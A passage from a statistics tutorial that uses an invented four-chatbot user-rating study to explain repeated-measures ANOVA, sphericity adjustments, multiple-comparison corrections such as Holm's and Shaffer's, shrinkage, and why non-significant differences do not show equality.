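To show why this matters, Lane rebuilds ANOVA from separate comparisons. With four chatbots, three comparisons are enough to capture every difference among the averages. One possible set is A against B, C against D, and the average of A and B against the average of C and D. Each has its own mean square for the gap and its own error variance. (All three are scaled so that their figures can be averaged, which is why the first two error variances are half the variances of the differences.)

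| Comparison | Mean square for the gap | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1.080 | 0.500 |
| C against D | 0.270 | 1.050 |
| A and B against C and D | 7.935 | 0.775 |
| Average | 3.095 | 0.775 |

The averages in the bottom row are the two mean squares that make up F. Averaging the error variances makes sense if all three comparisons have the same true error variance. Adding their degrees of freedom, 23 from each, makes sense if the comparisons are also uncorrelated. Sphericity means that both conditions hold. If it fails, the data contain less independent information than 3 and 69 degrees of freedom imply, and the p-value is too small.

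The table also shows that most of the significant F comes from the gap between A and B on one side and C and D on the other. Tested alone, that gap would give t = 3.20 (p = .004), but the researcher would be choosing the comparison after seeing the results. An overall test can pick up a pattern like this even when no single pair is significant. Wuensch describes a student who compared four groups and got a significant ANOVA but no significant pairs. The difference was between the two groups of men taken together and the two groups of women taken together.

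### Adjusting for unequal variances

The standard correction for a failure of sphericity doesn't change F but reduces both of its degrees of freedom, which makes the test stricter. The size of the reduction depends on a number called epsilon, which is 1 when sphericity holds and can fall as low as 1/(k − 1) with k chatbots, or one third with four.

The researcher has to estimate epsilon from the data. The Greenhouse-Geisser estimate tends to be slightly too low, which makes the test a little too strict. Lane points out that it falls below 1 in every sample even when sphericity holds exactly in the population. The Huynh-Feldt estimate is higher and gives the test more power, but it can allow too many false positives when sphericity fails badly.

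In the invented study, the Greenhouse-Geisser estimate is 0.91. Multiplying the degrees of freedom by this estimate changes them from 3 and 69 to 2.74 and 62.9, which raises the p-value from .011 to .014. The Huynh-Feldt formula gives 1.05, which software caps at 1, so this adjustment changes nothing. With 24 participants, the Greenhouse-Geisser estimate is no further below 1 than we would expect from chance if sphericity held.

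Blanca, Arnau and colleagues (2023), in *Repeated measures ANOVA and adjusted F-tests when sphericity is violated*, tested how much the choice matters. They simulated studies with three, four or six repeated measures, between 10 and 300 participants, and epsilon values from the minimum to 1. The true averages were equal in every study. They simulated 10,000 studies for each of 437 combinations of these settings.

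The unadjusted test's false positive rate was too high in every condition with an epsilon below 0.70, reaching 15.86% in the worst case. Between 0.70 and 0.90, the rate was more often around 6% or 7%. The rates for both adjusted tests stayed between 2.5% and 7.5% throughout.

Blanca and colleagues then compared the two adjustments against a tighter standard of 4.5% to 5.5%. Greenhouse-Geisser met it more often when epsilon was below 0.60, and Huynh-Feldt when it was 0.60 or higher. They recommend using this cutoff when the two adjustments lead to different conclusions, with epsilon taken from the Greenhouse-Geisser estimate. When epsilon is above 0.90, they expect the unadjusted test to do about as well as the Greenhouse-Geisser version. With this rule, researchers also wouldn't need Mauchly's test, a common preliminary check for sphericity that misses small violations and is unreliable when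 the data aren't bell-shaped.

The simulations used bell-shaped data, unlike ratings on a 7-point scale, so the cut-off of 0.60 is only a rough guide. (Lane repeats an older recommendation to switch at 0.75, using the Huynh-Feldt estimate.) For the invented study, every version gives the same answer at the .05 level.

Another option is a multivariate test, which doesn't assume sphericity. It gives more weight to the comparisons on which participants agree most. In Lane's invented example with ten people and four treatments, ANOVA gives p = .066 and the multivariate test gives p = .007, because one small difference is extremely consistent from person to person. The chatbot study has no such difference, and the multivariate test gives p = .026. The test has to estimate its weights from only 24 people, which leaves it with fewer degrees of freedom.

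### Does a significant overall test protect the pairwise tests?

Many researchers run the overall test and, if it is significant, compare all the pairs at the ordinary .05 level. This is Fisher's protected procedure, from 1935. In the invented study, the overall test is significant (p = .011), so the researcher would report that A beats C and D.

If all four chatbots are equal, the overall test is significant in only 5% of studies. Counting a significant pair only when the overall test is also significant therefore lowers the family-wise error rate from 20% to 5% or less.

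Problems arise when some of the chatbots differ and others don't. Frane (2019), in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*, explains why three conditions are a special case. If all three are equal, the overall test gives the protection just described. If two are equal and the third differs, only one comparison can produce a false positive, and the chance that it does is 5%. If all three differ, a false positive is impossible. Frane simulated a million studies for each of 45 set-ups with three separate groups, and the procedure's family-wise error rate never rose above 5%.

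This reasoning fails with four chatbots. Suppose B, C and D are equally good and A is far better. The overall test will almost always be significant because A differs, so it gives no protection against false positives when the researcher goes on to test B against C, B against D and C against D at .05 each. The chance of at least one false positive among those three tests is about 12% (it would be 14% if they were independent). If A is only slightly better, the overall test will sometimes be non-significant, and the chance will be lower. If A and B are equal, and so are C and D, there are two true null hypotheses and the chance can reach nearly 10%.

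This problem gets worse as chatbots are added, because more of them can be equal to one another while one differs. The maximum chance of at least one false positive is about 20% with five chatbots. With six it is about 29%, a figure the online textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons* takes from Hayter's 1986 work.

The overall test's protection fails in a very ordinary case. If A really were better than three equal chatbots, as in the tempting summary of the invented study, the overall test would not adequately protect against false positives in the comparisons among those three. Fisher's procedure is safe for a study of three chatbots, such as Schuchert and Holz's comparison of *Aura* with two ordinary chatbots, as long as the overall test's assumptions hold. With four versions, as in *MAESTRO*, the pairwise tests themselves need to be corrected.

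### Does the overall test have to come first?

A researcher who corrects the pairwise tests does not need a significant overall F-test first. Corrections such as Bonferroni's, Holm's and Tukey's control the family-wise error rate on their own. Requiring a significant F as well makes the analysis stricter than intended and so less able to find real differences.

Barnette and McLean (2005), in *Type I Error Of Four Pairwise Mean Comparison Procedures*, measured family-wise error rates by simulating studies with 3 to 10 equal groups. Tukey's test, used alone at the .05 level, had an average rate of 4.99%, almost exactly the intended 5%. When it was used only after a significant overall test, the rate fell to 3.87%. The other three corrections were already slightly strict when used alone, and requiring a significant overall test made them stricter.

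The overall test can also miss a difference that a direct comparison would find. It looks for all the ways in which four averages might differ, which makes it less sensitive when only one chatbot stands out. *Multiple Comparisons Among Treatment Means* suggests that tradition is the main reason for running it.

The overall test is useful to a researcher who has no particular pair in mind and wants to know whether the choice of chatbot makes any difference to ratings. But most people who run a chatbot study also want to know which chatbot to use, and a significant F doesn't show that. A non-significant F also shouldn't stop them from making a comparison that they planned and corrected for.

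### Which error term should a pairwise test use?

There is nothing wrong with any of the six paired t-tests on its own. A paired t-test of A and B uses only the ratings of A and B, so it needs no assumption about C and D. It also doesn't require sphericity, because there is only one set of differences.

Some textbooks and programs instead use the ANOVA's mean square for the remainder, 0.775, to calculate the standard error for every pair. This pooled error term has 69 degrees of freedom, compared with 23 for a paired t-test, which lowers the t needed for significance from 2.07 to 1.99. If sphericity holds, this is a small gain.

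If the variance of the difference scores isn't the same for every pair, the pooled error term is wrong for most pairs. In the invented study, the pooled standard error is √(2 × 0.775 / 24), or 0.25 points, for every pair. Calculated separately, the standard error is 0.20 points for the difference between A and B and 0.30 for the difference between C and D.

| Pair | Mean difference | Separate error term | Pooled error term |
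|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.30 | t = 1.47, p = .155 | t = 1.18, p = .24 |
| C − D | 0.15 | t = 0.51, p = .617 | t = 0.59, p = .56 |

Pooling makes the evidence for a difference look weaker for A and B, where participants largely agree, and stronger for C and D, where they don't. It doesn't change either conclusion here, but it does change the error rates. If the true variances were those of the invented study and there were no real differences, a pooled test at the .05 level would give a false positive in about 9% of studies for C and D, and in under 2% for A and B.

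These errors come from a data set whose epsilon of 0.91 hardly affected the overall test. Averaging makes the ANOVA fairly robust, but it also makes the pooled error term misleading for single pairs. A Greenhouse-Geisser adjustment doesn't fix this because, as Howell explains, a correction calculated from all the data can protect the overall test without protecting comparisons that use only part of the data.

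Maxwell (1980) compared five methods by simulation in *Pairwise Multiple Comparisons in Repeated Measures Designs*. Tukey's test with a common error term produced too many false positives when sphericity failed. Maxwell recommended a separate error term for each comparison and a Bonferroni correction. Howell similarly advises running as few comparisons as possible and using only the data that each one involves. Both recommendations amount to keeping the paired t-tests and changing the threshold for significance.

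### Comparing "significant" with "not significant"

Even if none of the six tests gives a false positive, a researcher can misinterpret the results when combining them. In the invented study, A is significantly better than C (p = .013) and B is not significantly better than C (p = .161). These two results don't show that A is better than B.

A leads C by 0.65 points and B leads C by 0.35, so the difference between those leads, 0.30, is A's lead over B. The direct test of that lead gave a p-value of .155. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.72, so the data don't show whether A is better than B.

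The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern described this mistake in the title of a paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). An earlier post on Gelman's blog, *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, has a simple example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is significant. Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference between them is 15, but its standard error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two experiments are compatible with each other.

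The .05 threshold is arbitrary and separates results as similar as .049 and .051, but even very different p-values can be weak evidence that two effects differ. The blog post *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) points out that p-values of .2 and .005, which most people would treat as no evidence and strong evidence, could easily come from two identical experiments. These p-values correspond to results 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. The gap of 1.5 is about what chance alone would produce, because the difference between two independent results has a standard error of 1.4 on the same scale.

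Suppose chatbots A and B are equally good and both are really half a point better than C. With 24 participants and the variances of the invented study, each comparison with C has about 50% power. In more than a quarter of such studies, one of these comparisons will be significant and the other won't, so the researcher will seem to have found that only one of the two equally good chatbots beats C.

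The mistake is common among professional scientists too. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals for *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011). To compare two effects, 78 articles tested the difference between them, and 79 made the mistake of relying on one being significant and the other not. The researchers thought most of the errors probably did little harm, but some contributed substantially to an article's main conclusions.

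Chatbot researchers can make the same mistake when comparing tasks. They might report that A beat D significantly on writing tasks but not on coding tasks, and conclude that A's advantage is specific to writing. To support this, they would need to subtract each participant's A − D difference for coding from the same person's A − D difference for writing, and test whether the average of the results is zero. These results usually vary more from person to person than the difference on either task does, so a study that could barely detect A's lead on one task will rarely have enough participants to show that the lead depends on the task.

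## Which correction suits six comparisons among four chatbots?

Comparing all four chatbots pair by pair calls for a stricter threshold than .05, and there are several ways to set one. In the invented study, some corrections leave A significantly ahead of D only, while others leave it ahead of both C and D.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With six pairs, a difference is significant only if its p-value is at or below .05/6, or about .0083. The A − D difference (p = .006) meets this threshold, but the A − C difference (p = .013) does not.

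The Bonferroni correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Six tests with a false positive rate of .0083 each therefore have a family-wise error rate of at most .05, however the tests are related. But the correction is stricter than it needs to be. If all four chatbots are equal, the overlap between the pairs lowers the actual rate to about .04. If three are equal and the fourth differs, only three tests can give a false positive, and the rate is at most .025.

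Sture Holm's 1979 method uses some of this slack. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with .05/6, the second with .05/5, the third with .05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the invented study, A − D passes the first step. The p-value for A − C must then be at or below .0100, but it is .013, so A − C fails. The procedure stops there, and the other four comparisons are treated as non-significant without being tested.

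Hemerik (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Multiple Testing* that Holm's method can safely raise its threshold after each rejection. Suppose three of the six equalities are true. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all three of their p-values are above .05/3. As long as Holm's method has rejected only false equalities, it has rejected at most three, so at least three remain and the threshold is no higher than .05/3. If the p-values of the true equalities are all above .05/3, the method therefore never rejects any of them. The same reasoning works for any number of true equalities.

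Holm's method detects every difference that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, because its first threshold is the same and all the later ones are higher. It also needs no extra assumptions. The only real reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that it has simple matching confidence intervals, which stepwise methods like Holm's lack. The 99.17% interval for A's lead over D is 0.03 to 1.57 points, and the interval for its lead over C is −0.05 to 1.35.

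### Shaffer's method

Holm's second threshold allows for five true equalities, but four chatbots can't have exactly five, because if A equals C and C equals D, then A also equals D. Juliet Shaffer showed in 1986 that this kind of logic allows higher thresholds.

The possible numbers of true equalities come from the ways of sorting four chatbots into groups of equals:

| Sizes of the groups | Ways to form them | True equalities |
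|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

A group of three chatbots with equal means contains three equal pairs, and a group of two contains one, so if any of the six equalities is false, at most three can be true.

This gives Shaffer's divisors, which are 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. At the first step, all six equalities might be true, so the divisor is 6. At the second, at least one is false, so at most three can be true. The maximum is still three with two or three false, then drops to two with four false and one with five false.

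| Pair | p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Shaffer threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A − D | .006 | .0083 | .0083 | .0083 |
| A − C | .013 | .0083 | .0100 | .0167 |
| B − D | .073 | .0083 | .0125 | .0167 |
| A − B | .155 | .0083 | .0167 | .0167 |
| B − C | .161 | .0083 | .0250 | .0250 |
| C − D | .617 | .0083 | .0500 | .0500 |

A − D passes as before. A − C now passes too, because its p-value of .013 is below .0167, and the procedure stops at B − D. Under Shaffer's method, A is better than both C and D.

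The second step assumes that A and D really differ, although this was only just inferred from the data. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) shows in general that later tests may treat earlier rejections as correct. If the first rejection was wrong, the study already has a false positive, and further errors can't raise the probability of having at least one.

Papers can present the same results as adjusted p-values. An adjusted p-value is the smallest family-wise error rate at which the pair is significant under that procedure. For A − C it is .078 with Bonferroni, .065 with Holm and .039 with Shaffer.

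Shaffer also proposed a more powerful version that accounts for which pairs have already been rejected. If the first two rejections had been A − D and B − C, no three chatbots could all be equal, because every group of three contains one of those pairs. At most two equalities could still be true, so the third divisor would be 2 instead of 3. In the invented study, the first two rejections were A − D and A − C. B, C and D could still all be equal, so this version changes nothing.

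Shaffer's procedure gains more over Holm's when there are more conditions. Donoghue's *Implementing Shaffer's multiple comparison procedure for a large number of groups* compares 11 methods of cluster analysis, which makes 55 pairs. After 43 rejections, Holm's divisor would be 12, but at most 8 of the remaining equalities can be true together, so Shaffer's would be 8. That number is hard to find by hand for 11 methods but easy for four chatbots.

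Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer all use the same first threshold, so they are equally likely to find at least one difference. If the p-value for A − D had been .009, none of them would have found any. The stepwise methods help researchers find *further* differences after the first, and Shaffer's is the best of the three for comparing all pairs of four chatbots. But the researcher has to choose it before seeing the results. Switching from Holm to Shaffer because A − C narrowly failed would also give a chance difference a second opportunity to count as significant.

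### The principle behind both methods

Holm's and Shaffer's methods are both shortcuts for a more general procedure called closed testing. To conclude that two chatbots differ, the researcher has to reject every possible combination of equalities that includes the equality of those two. Shaffer (1995), in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, a review of the field, works through this for four averages. In the invented study, five combinations include A = C:

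| Combination | Pairs it covers | Smallest p among them | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = B = C = D | 6 | .006 | .0083 |
| A = B = C | 3 | .013 | .0167 |
| A = C = D | 3 | .006 | .0167 |
| A = C and B = D | 2 | .013 | .0250 |
| A = C | 1 | .013 | .0500 |

The researcher can reject all five combinations that include A = C, so A and C differ. The same conclusion doesn't hold for B and D, because the researcher can't reject B = C = D, one of the combinations that include B = D. Its smallest p-value is .073, above the .0167 threshold.

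Closed testing controls the family-wise error rate because one of the combinations it tests contains exactly the equalities that are true. A false positive is possible only if the researcher rejects that combination, and a valid test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting it. The researcher doesn't need to know which combination it is, because closed testing includes a valid test of each.

Holm's method gives the same answers as closed testing with Bonferroni tests when every set of the six equalities is treated as possible. There are 63 such sets, but only 14 are logically distinct for four chatbots. A − C is not significant under Holm's method because its p-value of .013 is above the .01 threshold for a set of five equalities, which is logically impossible. Shaffer's method leaves out impossible sets.

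Closed testing also works with tests other than Bonferroni's. Hochberg's and Hommel's methods use a more powerful test of each combination, and many statistics programs offer them. But they assume the p-values are related in a certain way, and Donoghue notes that nobody had proved they control the error rate for all pairwise comparisons, though simulations were encouraging. In the invented study, only A − D is significant with either method. Tukey's test, also common for pairwise comparisons, usually relies on a pooled error term, which makes it inaccurate when the differences vary more for some pairs than for others.

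### Using the correlation between tests

None of these methods measures how strongly the six tests are related in the data. Resampling can do this by creating many artificial versions of the data in which no chatbot is better than any other.

For a single pair, the researcher can do this by flipping signs. If A and D are equally good and the participants' differences are symmetric around zero, a participant who rated A two points higher than D was equally likely to rate it two points lower. The researcher recalculates the average difference for every possible pattern of flipped signs. The p-value is the share of patterns with an average at least as far from zero as the observed average.

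Hemerik illustrates the test with six pairs of maize plants from an experiment by Charles Darwin. In 44 of the 64 sign patterns, the total difference was at least as large as the observed one, so p = .69. With 24 participants there are nearly 17 million patterns, and programs usually draw a random subset of them. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an evaluation of AI models on coding tasks, used every pattern for samples of up to 20 tasks, and used 100,000 random patterns for a sample of 36 tasks.

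Peter Westfall and Stanley Young extended resampling to several tests at once in 1993. Their method is known as maxT, because it uses the largest t statistic. Applied to the chatbot study, it has these steps:

1. For each participant, calculate all six differences between chatbots.
2. Choose a random set of participants and reverse all six differences for each of them.
3. Calculate the six t statistics and keep only the largest, ignoring its sign.
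4. Repeat this several thousand times. The cut-off is the value that the largest t exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.
5. Compare the six real t statistics with the cut-off. If any pass, remove those pairs and repeat the procedure for the rest.

Reversing a participant's six differences together preserves the relationship between the tests. If a high rating for A makes A − B, A − C and A − D all large, those three differences are also large together in the artificial data. The cut-off is lower when the tests are more closely related.

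Resampling gains little with four chatbots. If the deviations in the invented study are roughly bell-shaped, the first cut-off for t is about 2.8, compared with 2.89 for Bonferroni. A − D passes with 3.01, and removing it lowers the cut-off to a little over 2.7. A − C, at 2.69, is so close to this that we would need the individual ratings to tell whether it passes. So for six pairs, ruling out impossible combinations helps more than measuring the correlation. Resampling is more useful when participants rate the chatbots on several closely related scales, because thirty tests may then contain much less independent information than thirty unrelated tests would.

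Sign-flipping requires participants to be independent of one another and, for an exact p-value, differences that are symmetric around zero when the null hypothesis is true. The differences don't have to be bell-shaped or have the same variance for every participant. Symmetry is plausible if users find two chatbots interchangeable, but less so if most people slightly prefer B while a few strongly prefer D, because the differences could then average zero without being symmetric.

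Very small samples also limit how low the p-value can go. With N participants, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^N, because the observed pattern and its mirror image always count as at least as extreme as the observed result. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) used this test on eight paired differences, for which the minimum is 2/256, or .0078. Eight is also the fewest participants with which a comparison could pass the Bonferroni threshold for six pairs, and all eight would have to prefer the same chatbot.

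### Controlling the share of false findings

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls a different error rate, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when nothing is significant. A researcher who controls it at 5% accepts some false positives, as long as their share is at most 5% on average.

The procedure again sorts the p-values, but the thresholds are .05 × 1/6, .05 × 2/6, .05 × 3/6 and so on. The researcher starts with the largest p-value and works down until one is at or below its threshold. That comparison and all those with smaller p-values are significant. In the invented study, the four largest p-values are above their thresholds. The p-value for A − C, .013, is below its threshold of .0167, so A − C and A − D are both significant.

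This matches the result from Shaffer's method, but it supports a weaker claim. If A is far better than three equally good chatbots, the three comparisons with A will nearly always be significant, and the smallest p-value among the other three then only has to be below .033 to be significant too. The chance of at least one false positive is then between 8% and 9%.

Adding an obviously bad chatbot to a study therefore makes it easier to find differences among the others, because each significant difference from the bad chatbot raises the p-value thresholds for the remaining pairs. The procedure is meant to work this way, but it doesn't suit a study with six comparisons where readers will take each one as a claim about a particular product. It makes more sense for screening dozens of chatbots or rating questions to decide which to study further.

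People also confuse the family-wise error rate with the false discovery rate. A family-wise error rate of 5% doesn't mean that 5% of the significant results are false. As Shaffer points out, if every null hypothesis is true, every significant result is false. This is still the case when the false discovery rate is controlled at 5%, because that 5% is an average that includes studies with no significant results.

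### Asking fewer questions

Testing fewer comparisons can increase power more than switching to a better correction. The table uses a simple Bonferroni threshold for families of different sizes.

| Comparisons in the family | Threshold for each | Power with 24 participants if d_z is 0.6 | Participants for 80% power if d_z is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (all pairs on five scales) | .0017 | 30% | 105 |
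| 6 (all pairs) | .0083 | 53% | 80 |
| 3 (each chatbot against one baseline) | .0167 | 64% | 69 |
| 1 | .0500 | 80% | 52 |

The right family of comparisons depends on who will use the results. Shaffer describes a report on American school tests that compared 40 states and other jurisdictions, testing all 780 pairs at .05/780. An official in one state, however, would mostly care about the 39 comparisons involving that state, and could reasonably test them at .05/39. Some differences would then be significant for the official but not in the national report.

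Many chatbot studies have a natural baseline. If D is the company's current chatbot and A, B and C are possible replacements, only A − D, B − D and C − D matter. Holm's thresholds are then .0167, .025 and .05. A − D passes, and B − D fails at .073. Shaffer's logic doesn't help here, because any combination of these three equalities is possible. (Dunnett's test, designed for comparisons with a baseline, gains a little more power from the correlation between them, but its standard version assumes equal variances.)

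If A had been the baseline, both A − C and A − D would have been significant, even with plain Bonferroni. But this is only valid if the researcher chose A in advance, not after seeing that it had the highest average.

Researchers can also plan a comparison between groups of chatbots, called a contrast. Suppose A and B remember earlier conversations and C and D don't. To learn whether memory helps, the researcher can subtract each participant's average rating of C and D from their average rating of A and B. This contrast produced most of the significant F in the ANOVA, with a mean difference of 0.575 points (t = 3.20, p = .004). Averaging two ratings on each side also reduces the noise. The standard deviation of these differences is 0.88, compared with 1.30 for A − D, so the study has 80% power to detect a gap of 0.53 points rather than the 0.78 needed for A − D.

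If the memory contrast was the only planned question, the threshold is .05. If the researcher noticed the pattern only afterwards, Scheffé's method covers every possible contrast, but its cut-off is stricter. Assuming sphericity, t has to exceed 2.87. Without that assumption, the cut-off is 3.18, which the memory contrast narrowly exceeds. The result doesn't show that memory caused the difference, since A and B may share other features.

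If a study uses several rating scales, naming one main outcome in advance keeps the family at six tests. A researcher interested in only one comparison can instead put the scales in order. They test A against D on helpfulness at .05, then on trust at .05 if the first result was significant, and continue down the list until a result is non-significant. This controls the family-wise error rate without dividing .05, but if the first result is non-significant, the remaining scales are not tested.

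The researcher can also divide the .05 unequally. They might give .03 to the comparison between the new chatbot and the current one, and share the remaining .02 among the other five pairs. Any split chosen in advance is valid if the parts add up to .05.

### The case against correcting

Some researchers think routine corrections do more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that no adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons, because adjustments reduce false positives but make real effects easier to miss. Thomas Perneger also argued against Bonferroni corrections in 1998, objecting that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. For example, the A − C difference has a p-value of .013 whether or not the study also included chatbot B.

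Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, argues that the need for a correction depends on the claim being made. In his example, a researcher tests for gender differences in attitudes towards biology, chemistry and physics, and gets p-values of .011, .979 and .150. If the researcher claims that men and women differ on *at least one* of these subjects, a correction is needed because any of the three tests could produce a false positive. If the researcher makes a separate claim about each subject, no correction is needed because each claim rests on one test with a 5% false positive rate. Rubin writes that this would hold even for millions of tests in the same study. He accepts corrections for joint claims, but thinks that researchers often correct for a joint claim and then make only separate ones, which reduces power unnecessarily.

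Rubin is right that running more tests doesn't change the false positive rate of any one of them, but people rarely read a chatbot study as six separate claims. The abstract will mention the significant comparisons, and the reader will remember those. The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot described this problem in 1843, in a passage that Shaffer quotes. Someone looking for influences on the chance of a male birth could divide births by the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion. The public would hear only about the division that produced a striking result, and couldn't tell whether it was due to chance.

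The Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer corrections limit the chance of any false positive, whichever chatbots are truly equal. With at least 95% probability, every pair that differs significantly after correction really is different, so a researcher can name those pairs as well as make joint claims.

Treating comparisons as separate claims is reasonable when they have separate uses. If one team has to decide whether to replace D with A, and another is choosing between B and C, neither comparison needs to be corrected for the other. But if the researcher is looking for whichever chatbot stands out, the six tests should be corrected together. Printing all six uncorrected p-values next to the corrected ones lets readers who disagree apply their own rule.

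### Shrinking the differences instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, doubt that two treatments are ever exactly equal, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. Instead of a correction, they propose a multilevel model, which treats the true averages as draws from a common bell-shaped distribution and estimates how widely they are spread. The model then pulls the estimates towards each other, which is called shrinkage or partial pooling.

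Corrections like Bonferroni's leave the estimated differences alone and widen the intervals around them. Shrinkage makes the differences themselves smaller. Let σ be the standard error of each chatbot's average and τ the standard deviation of the true averages. In the simplest version of the model, every difference is multiplied by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

and its ratio to its own uncertainty, the z-score, is multiplied by the square root of that factor. If the chatbots are very similar, τ is small and the differences nearly vanish. If they are very different, the estimates hardly change.

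Gelman and colleagues tested this with simulations based on a study of test coaching in eight schools, which makes 28 pairs. The multilevel model again gave fewer significant results than uncorrected comparisons, but more of them had the right direction, as a proportion. When the true differences were small, uncorrected comparisons produced at least one significant result in 47% of simulated studies, and only 63% of the significant results had the right direction. With the multilevel model, the figures were 5% and 89%. When the true differences were twice as large, 12% of the uncorrected comparisons were significant and 86% of those had the right direction, compared with 3% and 96% for the model.

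In the invented study, the error variance from the ANOVA gives σ² = 0.775/24, or 0.032. The chatbots' averages vary more than this would explain, and the excess gives an estimated τ² of 0.097. The factor is therefore 0.75, which shrinks A's lead over D from 0.80 points to 0.60 and its lead over C from 0.65 to 0.49. Their z-scores fall from 3.15 to 2.73 and from 2.56 to 2.21, so both would still count as clear differences at the usual cut-off of 1.96.

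The estimate of τ is imprecise because it comes from just four averages. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.3 points, even if we treat the error variance as known. At the lower end, the factor is 0.22, A's lead over D is only 0.18 points, and none of the six differences is clear. At the upper end, the factor is 0.98 and there is almost no shrinkage. A full Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ instead of choosing one, but with four chatbots the result depends heavily on what the researcher assumed about τ beforehand. Gelman and colleagues note that large problems can provide more data for estimating such variances.

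The model also assumes that the researcher had no reason to expect one chatbot to be better than another. This would be wrong if D were a deliberately stripped-down version of A. The researcher could add that information to the model, but four chatbots leave little data to estimate its effect. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, a 2016 post on Gelman's blog, states that the calculations assume the model and prior assumptions are correct.

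For a study of 20 or 30 chatbots, a multilevel model would probably be better than correcting several hundred p-values. With four chatbots, the model is more useful as a supplement to tests corrected by Shaffer's method, to check how large A's lead is likely to be.

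## Does a non-significant difference mean two chatbots are equally good?

Four of the six uncorrected comparisons in the invented study were non-significant: A − B, B − C, B − D and C − D. This doesn't show that the two chatbots in each pair are equally good, because the data may be as consistent with a difference large enough to matter as with no difference.

The classic correction of this mistake is Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). They objected to calling medical trials with non-significant results "negative", since the word implies that the treatments don't differ. One of their examples is a trial that compared octreotide and sclerotherapy for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a reported sample size calculation had given 1,800. Even if the treatments had differed by as much as the researchers thought worthwhile, the trial had only a 5%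 chance of a significant result. A test at the .05 level has the same chance when there is no difference, so the trial could hardly distinguish between the two situations. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

The same misreading can delay a useful treatment. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attack patients. Together, the trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but doctors were slow to recognise this because only five of the trials had significant results.

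### What the intervals leave open

In the invented study, the comparison of C and D has a p-value of .617, but the two chatbots could still differ. The 95% interval for C's lead runs from −0.46 to 0.76 points, so C could be about three quarters of a point better than D, or D could be nearly half a point better than C.

| Pair | Observed difference | 95% interval | True difference that fits the data as well as zero does |
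|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.30 | −0.12 to 0.72 | 0.60 |
| B − C | 0.35 | −0.15 to 0.85 | 0.70 |
| B − D | 0.50 | −0.05 to 1.05 | 1.00 |
| C − D | 0.15 | −0.46 to 0.76 | 0.30 |

The last column comes from testing a null hypothesis other than zero. B's observed lead over D is 0.50 points, halfway between 0 and 1.00, so testing whether the true lead is 1.00 would give the same p-value (.073) as testing whether it is zero. If that p-value supports "no difference", it supports a lead of a full point equally well.

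Within a confidence interval, values near the observed difference fit the data best, and values at the ends fit much less well. Reporting "no difference between A and B" would therefore leave out that A is probably somewhat better, could be better by 0.7 points, and is unlikely to be worse by more than about 0.1.

Some papers instead draw an interval around each chatbot's average and treat overlap as a sign of equality. Overlap is a poor guide, especially when the same people rate every chatbot. If the person effects (differences in how generously participants rate) have a variance of 1.0, the 95% interval is 5.08 to 6.12 for A and 4.17 to 5.43 for D. These intervals overlap, yet the paired test of A against D gives p = .006. The separate intervals include the variation in generosity, which pairing removes, so the interval for the difference is the one to use.

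### Correcting, then reading the rest as equal

A stricter threshold makes non-significant results more common. With a Bonferroni or Holm correction for six comparisons, A − C (p = .013) joins the non-significant pairs, although its uncorrected 95% interval is 0.15 to 1.15. If the participants had rated five qualities and the researcher had corrected for all thirty tests, the threshold would be .0017, and even A − D (p = .006) would be non-significant. A researcher who reads non-significance as equality would then report that all four chatbots are equally helpful, even though the helpfulness ratings had not changed.

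Suppose B really is half a point better than D. With 24 participants, an uncorrected test misses this difference in about 56% of studies, and a test corrected to .05/6 misses it in about 82%. The correction reduces false claims that chatbots differ, but it also produces more non-significant results that can be misread as showing they are equal.

The correction is still worth making, because a researcher can avoid this problem by reporting corrected intervals. The Bonferroni interval for C − D is −0.70 to 1.00, which few readers would take as evidence of equality.

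### Two minutes with three sizes of model

In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence*, Volf and Frederiksen (2026) studied whether people notice the size of the language model behind a social robot. Nineteen people each talked for two minutes with three robots, shown as animated faces on a laptop. The robots used versions of Qwen3-VL with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Participants rated each conversation on 7-point scales and ranked the three robots at the end. Volf and Frederiksen reported no significant overall preference for the largest model and inferred that increasing model size brings diminishing returns.

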